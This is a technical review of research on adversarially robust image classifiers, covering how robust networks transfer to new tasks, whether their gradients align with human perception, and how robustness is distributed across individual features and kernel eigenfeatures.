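Salman and colleagues also propose that robustness and accuracy affect transfer separately, so that transfer should improve with accuracy when the radius is fixed and with robustness when accuracy is fixed. They trained six other architectures at radius 3, with ImageNet accuracies from 41% to 66%. These accuracies explained 97% of the variation in fine-tuned CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard networks. If both effects are real, the best radius could differ between tasks, depending on where the gain from robustness stops outweighing the loss of accuracy. That radius need not be the one at which any particular feature breaks.

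A calculation with two features shows how far the best radius can move. Take the source networks from the two-coordinate example used earlier, which differ only in how much weight they put on the fragile coordinate. Suppose each one's representation consists of the two coordinates, with the fragile one multiplied by that weight. In three new tasks, the robust coordinate has mean 1 in the direction of the label and standard deviation 1, and the fragile one has mean 0.3. The break radii are therefore 1 and 0.3 in every task, and only the noise in the fragile coordinate differs. The new final layer simply picks the class whose average representation is nearest, as a stand-in for a layer trained on limited data. Its accuracy is:

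| Source's weight on the fragile coordinate, relative to the robust one | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (training radius close to 0) | 99.9% | 90.7% | 63.0% |
| 3.9 | 98.4% | 94.1% | 69.4% |
| 2.0 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 80.8% |
| 0.87 (largest training radius) | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.1% |

The three tasks have the same two break radii, but the best source network is nearly standard for one, slightly robust for another and highly robust for the third. Transfer here depends on whether the representation scales the two coordinates so that their noise is about equal. A final layer trained on unlimited data could undo the scaling, and the differences between source networks would vanish.

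### The benefit is largest when data are scarce

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training images for the new task. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones, trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 3 and ℓ∞ radii 4/255 and 8/255. They retrained the final layer and the last few blocks of the network, a method between the two described above. Retraining one or three blocks generally worked better than retraining none or nine.

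The table compares the standard network with the one trained at ℓ2 radius 3, after retraining three blocks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | KMNIST, standard | KMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5% | 51.9% | 23.5% | 37.9% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
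| 400 | 66.8% | 71.7% | 37.3% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 71.7% |
| 1,600 | 79.7% | 83.8% | 62.1% | 77.8% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| 6,400 | 87.3% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 90.5% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| 25,600 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| All | 95.4% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% |

On SVHN, the robust network leads by 25 percentage points with 400 images and by less than one with the full set of 73,257. This makes sense if the standard network's features contain the necessary information in a form that is harder to use. The new layers must rely on those features when there are few images, but can learn their own when there are many.

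The best radius again depends on the task. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, the network trained at 4/255 reached 79.5% and the one trained at 8/255 reached 76.1%, compared with 78.5% for the standard network. On KMNIST with 1,600 images, the network trained at 8/255 did better, reaching 85.5% compared with 83.7% at 4/255. Utrera and colleagues suggest that a large radius destroys low-level features that help with CIFAR, whose images resemble those in ImageNet. Across these results and those of Salman and colleagues, the smallest radii roughly work best for fine-grained photographs, larger ones for CIFAR, and the largest for handwritten characters.

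Utrera and colleagues also trained a network on images with random noise of ℓ2 length at most 3. It transferred better than the standard network, though not as well as the adversarially trained ones. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.0%, compared with 57.9% for the network trained on worst-case perturbations of the same size. A network can therefore become more reusable while keeping most of the features that an adversary could exploit.

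### An explanation in terms of information

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, try to explain these gains with information theory. They start from the sensitivity matrix S, which describes how strongly a network's representation responds to small changes in the input. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ give the sensitivity in n perpendicular directions, one for each input value. For a small perturbation of length ε, the change in the representation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions before and after, is approximately

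$$\text{worst case: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{random noise: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}{n}$$

Adversarial training penalises the largest sensitivity, while random noise penalises only the average, which can stay small even if a few directions are very sensitive. This is consistent with random noise helping less. The derivation allows the eigenvalues to fall into two groups but does not require it.

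By this argument, adversarial training reduces the information about the input that the classifier effectively uses. Yet other researchers had reconstructed images far better from a robust network's representation than from a standard network's. Terzi and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict by distinguishing the information a representation contains from the information the classifier uses. They measure the information used by adding noise to the weights in the directions that matter least for the original task, then checking how much information about the input remains. A robust network's representation may retain details of the image that its own classifier doesn't use but a new final layer can.

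This predicts that robust networks should help most when the new task is unlike the old one. Terzi and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-50 networks trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of radius 3 on ImageNet, or 1 on CIFAR. With a new final layer, the robust ImageNet network scored 76.9% on SVHN, compared with 50.5% for the standard one. But on dog breeds, where the photographs come from ImageNet itself, the robust network scored only 66.3%, compared with 88.4% for the standard one. The standard network also did better when moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (80.2% against 74.5%), but the robust one did better from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (44.9% against 35.8%). Across tasks, the robust network's advantage grew with the measured distance between the datasets.

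Terzi and colleagues conclude that robustness lowers a network's accuracy on its original task but makes it more useful for other tasks. They used only one radius per source, which probably exaggerates this tradeoff. Their robust network scored 40.5% at identifying car models, compared with 50.1% for the standard one. Salman and colleagues also found a loss on cars at radius 3, but a gain of almost three points at radius 0.5.

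Image reconstruction worked best at an intermediate radius. At larger radii the reconstructions lost detail, and at smaller ones the network was not smooth enough for the optimisation to succeed. Reconstruction quality therefore rises and then falls with radius for different reasons, much as smoothness and gradient similarity could jointly explain the peak in adversarial transfer.

Terzi and colleagues also found that the overall size of a network's weights decreased only at training radii above 1, and they suggest there may be two regimes. This is weak evidence for two groups of features, because ResNets rescale the output of most layers, so the size of many weights has no direct effect on what the network computes.

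### Transformers and large pretrained models

Later results with large pretrained models look less favourable to robust networks, but they mostly concern large radii. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, which matches images with text, makes it more robust on other datasets but noticeably less accurate on clean images. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP's accuracy at recognising car models fell from 52.1% to as little as 15.2% after adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also found that the original CLIP was more accurate on clean images than versions fine-tuned at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

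On an image 224 pixels wide, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 3. At that radius, Salman and colleagues' ResNets already did worse than standard ones on most of the original datasets. The CLIP results therefore agree with the ResNet results at this radius, but do not show whether a radius of 0.1 or 0.5 would help. The experiments also differ because CLIP needs no new final layer, and fine-tuning it on a small dataset may damage its general knowledge even when the images are not perturbed.

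The type of task still matters. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested encoders on judging which of two images is more similar to a third. Versions of CLIP and DINO (an encoder trained without labels) that were adversarially trained at 4/255 did better on unperturbed images than the originals.

Robustness itself can carry over to new tasks. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) found that convolutional networks keep part of their robustness when the old weights stay frozen. When researchers fine-tune all the weights, choosing a transformer improves robustness more than making a convolutional network robust beforehand. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of simplified transformers that learn each new task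 from examples in their input, without fine-tuning. Adversarial pretraining makes their predictions as robust as possible on new tasks of the same family, but it can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

### Usefulness across training methods

In the results so far, the benefit of robustness changes gradually with the radius and the task. Li and colleagues compared images rebuilt from a robust network with images rebuilt from a standard one, and the contrast looks more like a difference in kind. Besides supervised training, they used three methods without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and a diffusion model, which removes noise.

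A set's relative usefulness is the share of a method's original accuracy that it preserves, and its worst-case relative usefulness is the lowest value among the four methods. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 0.672 for the robust images and 0.134 for the non-robust ones. (By this definition the second figure should be lower still, because they list 0.074 for contrastive learning.)

Under supervised training, the two sets differ much less, at 0.880 and 0.645. Non-robust features can therefore be nearly as useful as robust ones for one method and almost useless for another. Their usefulness drops sharply under three of the methods, whereas one would expect weaker versions of robust features to lose some usefulness under every method. Non-robust images built from a network trained by contrastive learning show the same pattern on CIFAR-10. In one version of that experiment, the images gave 60.0% accuracy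 with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised training, and less with the other two methods.

But any two sets of images built to differ will get different scores. Suppose break radii are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a feature's relative usefulness is half its break radius. If each set's score were the average over its features, the set with break radii below 0.5 would score 0.125 and the other would score 0.625. These scores are close to the reported ones, even though the break radii in this example have no gap. Two tight clusters of features could give the same scores.

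The construction also exaggerates the contrast. Li and colleagues did not limit how much they changed images to make them robust, but they kept the non-robust changes within an ℓ2 length of 0.5. The sets therefore differ both in how visible the changes are and in which network guided them. They also define a feature as a filter that turns one image into another, rather than as a single number such as a neuron's activation, so their scores describe whole collections of features.

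Their other results make both distinctions less clear. Networks trained on robust CIFAR-10 images were not very robust. Against a strong combination of attacks at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, their accuracy was 3.5% with supervised training and 0.2% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between training methods is not absolute either. An attack designed for contrastive learning left a classifier with 70.3% accuracy. Removing the parts of the attack specific to contrastive learning lowered this to 59.8%, and replacing the attack's loss with a simpler one lowered it to 33.2%.

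Rebuilding the images from networks trained at many radii, with the same limit on every alteration, would be more informative. But two groups of features could still produce a gradual rise in worst-case usefulness.

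## How far slightly robust features match human perception

People barely react to the perturbations that fool a standard network, so some of what the network responds to means little to them. When perturbations are computed on a highly robust network, a person can often see the new class appear in the image. Networks trained at small radii show some of the same effect, but most of the evidence for this is a handful of pictures. In an experiment with human observers, a training radius of 1 worked much less well than a radius of 3.

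### Following a network's gradient

The gradient of a class score shows how much the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. To test whether the gradient means anything to a person, researchers change an image step by step in the direction that raises the score of a target class, such as "cat". The image becomes grainy with a standard network but starts to look like a cat with an adversarially trained one. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) call this property perceptually aligned gradients in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*

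The procedure is a targeted PGD attack that allows much larger changes than usual. Kaur and colleagues allowed changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 40 on ImageNet photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. If spread evenly, a change of 40 would move every value by about 26 steps out of 255.

Researchers also use the term for a simpler test, in which they display the gradient at the original image as a picture and check whether it highlights the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that these are different phenomena. A network could pass one test and fail the other, because the displayed gradient describes the network only near the original image, while a large attack moves far from it.

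A gradient that looks meaningless is weak evidence that a network's features are meaningless. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses robust classifiers to guide image generation, cites an earlier finding that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of each score but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

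Researchers first judged alignment with human perception by looking at images. As late as 2023, Ganz, Kawar and Elad wrote in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that no quantitative measure existed, and they judged their own altered images by eye. Srinivas and colleagues proposed a numerical score that same year.

### Networks trained at small radii

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tested whether a network needs high robustness for its gradients to align with human perception. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, at ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255. They then tested the SVHN networks on MNIST digits without further training, which they call a zero-shot task. For comparison, they trained SVHN networks on images with random noise at four strengths,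 shown here beside the corresponding radii.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack at 4/255 | CIFAR-10, attack at 8/255 | SVHN, clean | SVHN to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 54.0% | – |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 95.4% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% | 94.7% | 75.7% | 72.1% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% | 93.3% | 77.3% | 74.3% |
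| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% | 90.0% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained at 1/255 is as accurate as the standard one on clean images but fails almost completely under an attack at 8/255. Aggarwal and colleagues report that its gradients still line up well with the object in the image, while those of the standard network look like a noisy copy of the photograph. Their untargeted attacks at 32/255 only added noise when computed on the standard network, but on the other networks they often turned the object into one of a different class, such as a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer or a truck into a car.

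These conclusions come from the researchers' own reading of a few sample pictures. They asked no observers and computed no score, so their work doesn't show whether gradients at 1/255 are as recognisable as those at 8/255 or only better than noise. Their smallest radius is also too large for the pictures to cover the networks that have most in common with standard ones. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.22, seven times the radius of 1/32 at which rebuilt test images suited a standard network best.

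The zero-shot results show a large gain at the smallest radius and a loss at the largest. Networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy rose from 75.1% with standard training to 82.4% at a radius of 0.1, then fell to 74.0% at 0.3. Aggarwal and colleagues see the gains as a benefit of more interpretable features. But random noise gave nearly the same gains, raising USPS accuracy to 81.8%, so they don't require worst-case robustness. Aligned gradients could still be the cause, since noise can produce those too.

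Their last task was weakly supervised localisation, drawing a box around an object after training only on image labels. They used photographs of bird species and training radii of 0.5, 1 and 2. (They do not give the norm, but it is probably ℓ2, judging by the values.) A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. The standard network drew a correct box in 60.4% of photographs. This rose to 77.9% at radius 0.5, then fell to 74.6% at 1 and 69.9% at 2. Accuracy at naming the species fell with each increase in radius, from 81.1% for the standard network to 70.0% at radius 2.

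The localisation scores depend only on the box, not on whether the network names the species correctly, so misclassification alone doesn't explain their decline at larger radii. If good boxes depend on aligned gradients, alignment on this task peaked at a radius below 1. But neither the localisation scores nor the zero-shot scores measure alignment directly.

### Highly robust and randomly smoothed networks

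Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at single neurons in the representation layer instead of class scores. This matters because each neuron is a feature with its own break radius, whereas a class score combines many of them. They trained a ResNet-50 at ℓ2 radius 3 on Restricted ImageNet, and another on the full ImageNet. Starting from a photograph or from random noise, they changed the image to make one neuron as active as possible:

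$$\max_{\delta}\; g_i(x_0+\delta)$$

where g_i is the activation of neuron i. They limited δ to a length of 1,000, which in practice is no limit, since no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart.

Engstrom and colleagues optimised images to activate individual neurons. In a standard network, the result was usually either close to the starting image or an abstract pattern. The robust network produced patterns a person could recognise, and each neuron gave the same pattern from different starting images. The test photographs that activated a neuron most also contained its pattern. The researchers could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest intact by stopping the optimisation early.

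They also altered images to match a target's whole representation, as with the rebuilt test images. With the robust network, the altered image resembled its target, even when the target's class was not in the training data. Some visible features of the target appeared even when they kept the alteration too small for the representations to match. But all these pictures come from networks trained at radius 3, so they cover only one end of the range.

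Kaur and colleagues studied a different kind of robust classifier, in which a network's output is averaged over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+u)\right]$$

This method is called randomised smoothing. A larger σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. At σ = 0.5 the altered images resembled their target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, an image generated for the class "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes.

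At a noise level of σ = 1, the optimisation tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the target class across the image. Partial alignment in these networks therefore means that parts of an object are recognisable but the whole is not, which fits the suggestion by Springer and colleagues that non-robust features respond to parts of meaningful patterns. However, the experiment covered only three noise levels, and it is unclear which of them corresponds to a slightly robust network, because random noise does far less damage than a worst-case perturbation of the same length.

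### Alignment rises and then falls

Srinivas and colleagues explain alignment geometrically. They assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small random change u to an image then has one part along the surface and another part, u_off, that leads away from it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes away from the surface affect its output much less than random changes in general, which means that the following ratio is small:

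$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}$$

For very small noise with variance s² in each direction, f(x+u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of the gradient and u. The numerator is then s² times the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part, and the denominator is s² times the squared length of the whole gradient. The s² cancels, so the ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-surface part. A network with a low ratio has gradients that point towards other natural-looking images.

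Robust training should lower this ratio even though it penalises sensitivity in all directions, because it should reduce off-surface sensitivity first. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to classify images, but it can lose its sensitivity to off-surface changes without becoming less accurate.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier stay within the part of the surface that carries information about the label. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that such gradients match human perception. This hypothesis is open to doubt because the useful non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found also carry information about the label, so the best possible classifier would use them whether or not a person could recognise them.

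To test the theory, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 using a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths and from ten random starts. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

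Their alignment score compares a network's gradient with the direction in which an image becomes a more probable example of its class. They estimated this direction with a diffusion model and compared the two using LPIPS, a similarity measure designed to match human judgements. On CIFAR-10, alignment rose gradually with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, for all three training methods. It also declined in excessively robust networks on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. On full-size ImageNet, they report only a rise.

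Srinivas and colleagues divide this course into three regimes: weak robustness, Bayes-aligned robustness (named after the ideal, or Bayes optimal, classifier) and excessive robustness. The regimes describe whole networks rather than groups of features, and the measurements change gradually from one regime to the next. The score is also computed without human participants. LPIPS compares images by the activations of AlexNet, a standard network, and the diffusion model responds to the background of an image as well as the object.

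The theory also suggests that early gains in alignment may be unrelated to useful features. A function that varies only off the surface has the same value for every natural image, so it cannot predict a label. Slight adversarial training could make gradients look much better by removing sensitivity to off-surface changes, without changing the network's useful features or their break radii.

### Training for alignment without adversarial examples

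Ganz and colleagues reversed the usual experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images, then measured their robustness. The training loss adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L + \lambda \sum_{c} \left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_c(x),\; t_c(x)\right)\right)$$

where f_c is the network's output for class c, t_c(x) is the direction in which the gradient should point, and λ sets how much alignment counts. One simple choice of t_c points from the current image to the average of all training images in class c. A more elaborate one comes from a diffusion model. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

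| Training | Clean images | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligned gradients are therefore enough to make a network fairly robust. As λ increased, the altered images looked more like their target classes and the networks became more robust. At ℓ2 radius 1, the network aligned with a diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the one adversarially trained at radius 0.5.

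Aiming gradients at class averages gives 47.3% accuracy at radius 0.5, even though few people would recognise the average of thousands of dog photographs as a dog. The averages are blurred, so they contain broad patterns and little fine detail, and Goh's linear analysis found that fine detail gives the more fragile features. Perhaps keeping fine detail out of the gradients is enough to produce robustness, whether or not people can recognise what the gradients show.

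The finding that alignment produces robustness is compatible with the decline that Srinivas and colleagues observed, because a network can also become harder to fool by losing sensitivity to real differences between images, which makes it less aligned.

### Experiments with human observers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10, and used these and a standard network to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. They recruited 119 people online, showed them the images for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of the nine categories.

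The largest alterations in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, which would change every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly. Random noise of this size raised people's error rate only slightly, from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

When alterations computed on the network trained at radius 3 were designed only to hide the original animal, about 90% of people's answers at length 30 did not name it. When they were designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations from the network trained at radius 10 were about as effective at suggesting a particular animal, while those from the standard network had almost no effect on either task. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, barely changed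 how often people failed to name the original animal.

The network trained at radius 1 was much less effective than the one trained at 3. Gaziv and colleagues ranked the networks by the smallest alteration at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time. This was 9 for a training radius of 3 and 11 for a radius of 10, and the standard network never reached the threshold. They list 196 for a radius of 1, but the measure is defined only for lengths from 0 to 30, so the safest conclusion is only that this network did poorly.

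The best of these training radii is therefore 3 for people, compared with about 0.1 to 1 for attacks on standard convolutional networks. Two groups of features could explain this difference if people, like the robust destination in the earlier two-coordinate example, rely less on the fragile group. Gaziv and colleagues found weak alignment at radius 1 but did not test smaller radii, so their results do not show how alignment begins.

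*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people and neural networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. The researchers started from random noise and altered it until it produced the same activations as a photograph at one stage of a network. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical. If the network's features matched human perception, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object as the one in the photograph.

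About 20 people per experiment sorted metamers from ten standard networks into 16 categories. People recognised metamers less well from stage to stage and were close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Changes to training or architecture made metamers more recognisable, but late-stage metamers from every network tested remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Recognisability did not follow adversarial robustness closely, as some changes made metamers more recognisable without improving the usual measures of robustness.

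This test is harder than that of Engstrom and colleagues, who judged by eye whether an image with a matching representation resembled its target. It also concerns a different failure, because following a network's gradient might add recognisable features to an image even if the network is insensitive to other features that people rely on. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also tended to misidentify the metamers that people could not recognise, so part of the mismatch is specific to each network.

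Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extend the method from people's answers to brain activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, they use altered images to control selected neurons deep in the brain.

### What partial alignment could mean

The gradient of a class score is a weighted sum of the gradients of single neurons. If changing an image along this gradient produces a half-recognisable picture, every neuron may respond to a half-recognisable pattern, or some may respond to clear patterns and others to patterns that nobody recognises.

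A picture of a network's input gradient overrepresents fragile features. The gradient of a linear feature with usefulness ρ and ℓ2 break radius b has length ρ/b, so a feature with a break radius of 0.1 contributes ten times as much as an equally useful one with a break radius of 1, if the final layer gives them equal weight.

The two-coordinate data show how smooth a mixture can look. Suppose that people recognise the robust coordinate perfectly and the fragile one not at all, and that the standard network again has leftover weights on coordinates that are always zero. These leftover weights are its off-surface sensitivity. The squared gradient then divides as follows:

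| Network | Weight on fragile coordinate, relative to robust one | Share along the surface | Share that people recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with leftover weights | 10 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Trained at a radius close to 0 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Trained at a larger radius | 3.9 | 100% | 6% |
| Larger still | 2.0 | 100% | 20% |
| Largest | 0.87 | 100% | 57% |

Off-manifold robustness improves as soon as the radius starts to grow, while recognisability grows slowly and is still low at radii where the network has already changed a great deal. Two useful features, one fully recognisable and the other not at all, are enough to produce both effects. The example does not produce the later decline in alignment. That would require the ideal gradient to contain some of the fragile coordinate too, so that a very robust network's gradient would contain too little of it.

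The scattered pieces that Kaur and colleagues saw at low noise suggest that slightly robust features are each somewhat recognisable. The results of Ganz and colleagues could instead point to a mixture of recognisable and unrecognisable features. Training a ResNet-18 to match target gradients lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points, perhaps because it lost useful features that people don't recognise. But the same training with a diffusion model raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%, so the ResNet's loss may be due more to its architecture or the imperfect target gradients.

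A more direct test would be to make single-neuron pictures like those of Engstrom and colleagues for networks trained at several small radii, and ask people to rate how clear each one is. If most neurons were either clear or meaningless, and only the proportions changed with the radius, partial alignment would be a mixture of the two kinds. Intermediate ratings would be harder to interpret, because a single neuron can combine a recognisable direction with an unrecognisable one.

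## How robustness scores are distributed across the features of one network

Most of the evidence so far compares whole networks, and nearly all of it could have come from features that fall into just two groups, robust and non-robust. A more direct approach is to score every feature in a single network and look at how the scores are distributed. Researchers have done this for kernel eigenfeatures, which come from a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, and to some extent for neurons. They report no gap between robust and non-robust features, but they did not test for one. The scores also depend on the perturbation radius, the strength of the attack and the choice of features.

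### What a split would look like

If features fall into two groups, their break radii should form two clusters with a nearly empty range between them. The gap should also appear under several norms and on several datasets, because a change of norm can reverse the order of two features. A search for such a gap could go like this:

1. Choose the features, such as the 2,048 neurons in the representation layer of a ResNet-50.
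2. Estimate the usefulness of each feature on test images, and discard those whose usefulness may be zero.
3. Attack each remaining feature separately at a series of radii, and find the radius at which its correlation with the label reaches zero.
4. Plot a histogram of these break radii and test whether it has more than one peak.
5. Repeat with other norms, datasets and training radii.

Without the second step, useless features would form a false cluster, because their break radii are close to zero no matter how insensitive they are. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.01, so a feature with a measured usefulness of 0.01 may well be useless.

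The dip test, a common test for the fourth step, measures how far the distribution of the scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. It assumes independent scores, but a network may contain many near-copies of the same neuron, and 50 copies would produce a peak of their own. The test can also miss real groups, because two equally large, bell-shaped groups of the same width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

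The number of peaks also depends on the scale of the histogram. Suppose half the break radii are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half evenly between 0 and 2. On a linear scale, the histogram is high up to 0.1 and low after that, so it has one peak. On a logarithmic scale it has two, one near 0.1 and one near 2. An empty gap is better evidence of a binary split than a second peak is, because the gap stays empty on any scale.

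A gap would also show up in a count of the robust features at each radius. The count stays the same from about 0.2 to 0.7 if the break radii cluster tightly around 0.1 and 1, but falls steadily if they are evenly spread.

These measurements take a lot of computation because each neuron requires a separate attack. Testing 2,048 neurons on 1,000 images at ten radii, with 100 attack steps each, takes about two billion gradient computations.

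### Scores at a single radius exaggerate the contrast

A cheaper method is to attack every feature at one radius and record how accurately it still predicts the label. These scores can form two clusters even if the break radii do not. Take linear features for a two-class task, all with usefulness 0.5 and normally distributed within each class. Each has an accuracy of 72% on clean images. Under attack, their accuracy depends on the break radius as follows:

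| Break radius, relative to the attack radius | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 4% | 28% | 50% | 61% | 67% | 69% |

Features that break at radii well below the attack radius score close to 0%, and those that break well above it score close to 72%. If break radii were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 1/64 of the attack radius to 64 times it, two-thirds of the features would score either below 5% or above 66%. A histogram of the scores would then have two clear peaks, even though the break radii have no gap.

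### How a kernel divides a network's prediction into features

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, define features without choosing particular neurons. They start from the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly a network treats two images. For a network with output f and weights w, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top\, \nabla_w f(x')$$

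The gradients describe how each output would change if the weights changed slightly. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) explains that a training step correcting the output for x′ also changes the output for x, by an amount proportional to Θ(x, x′).

In most networks the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinitely wide layers and a very low learning rate, it stays constant, and there is a formula for the fully trained network. If X stands for the n training images and Y for their labels (+1 or −1), the prediction is

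$$f(x) = \Theta(x,X)^\top\, \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\, Y$$

Here Θ(X,X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training images. Like any symmetric matrix, it can be written as a sum over perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. This splits the prediction into n parts, the kernel eigenfeatures:

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\; v_i^\top Y$$

The eigenvector vᵢ assigns a number to every training image. The factor vᵢᵀY measures how well these numbers match the labels, and the rest of the formula extends the pattern to a new image x. Each eigenfeature is therefore a function from images to numbers, and the sum of the eigenfeatures is the network's prediction.

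The network learns eigenfeatures with larger eigenvalues faster. After training for a time t at learning rate η, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of the i-th eigenfeature, where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. By the time it has learned 99% of one eigenfeature, it has learned less than 5% of another whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller.

A linear network shows why eigenvalues might also be related to robustness. Its kernel is the dot product x·x′. If the images have mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ along their i-th principal direction uᵢ, then

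$$\lambda_i = n\,\sigma_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \rho_i\,\frac{u_i\cdot x}{\sigma_i}$$

The eigenfeatures are the principal components that Goh analysed, each multiplied by its usefulness ρᵢ. Their ℓ2 break radii are ρᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is the square root of the eigenvalue, so among equally useful eigenfeatures the break radius grows with σᵢ. The variances of natural images along their principal components fall off smoothly, so in a linear network a gap in the break radii could only come from a gap in usefulness.

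Tsilivis and Kempe also tested whether perturbations computed from the kernel alone work against trained networks. They trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 neurons at a low learning rate. The kernel perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as direct attacks did, eventually to zero. This supports the approximation for wide networks trained slowly, but not for networks like ResNet-50.

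### Scores of the first 100 eigenfeatures

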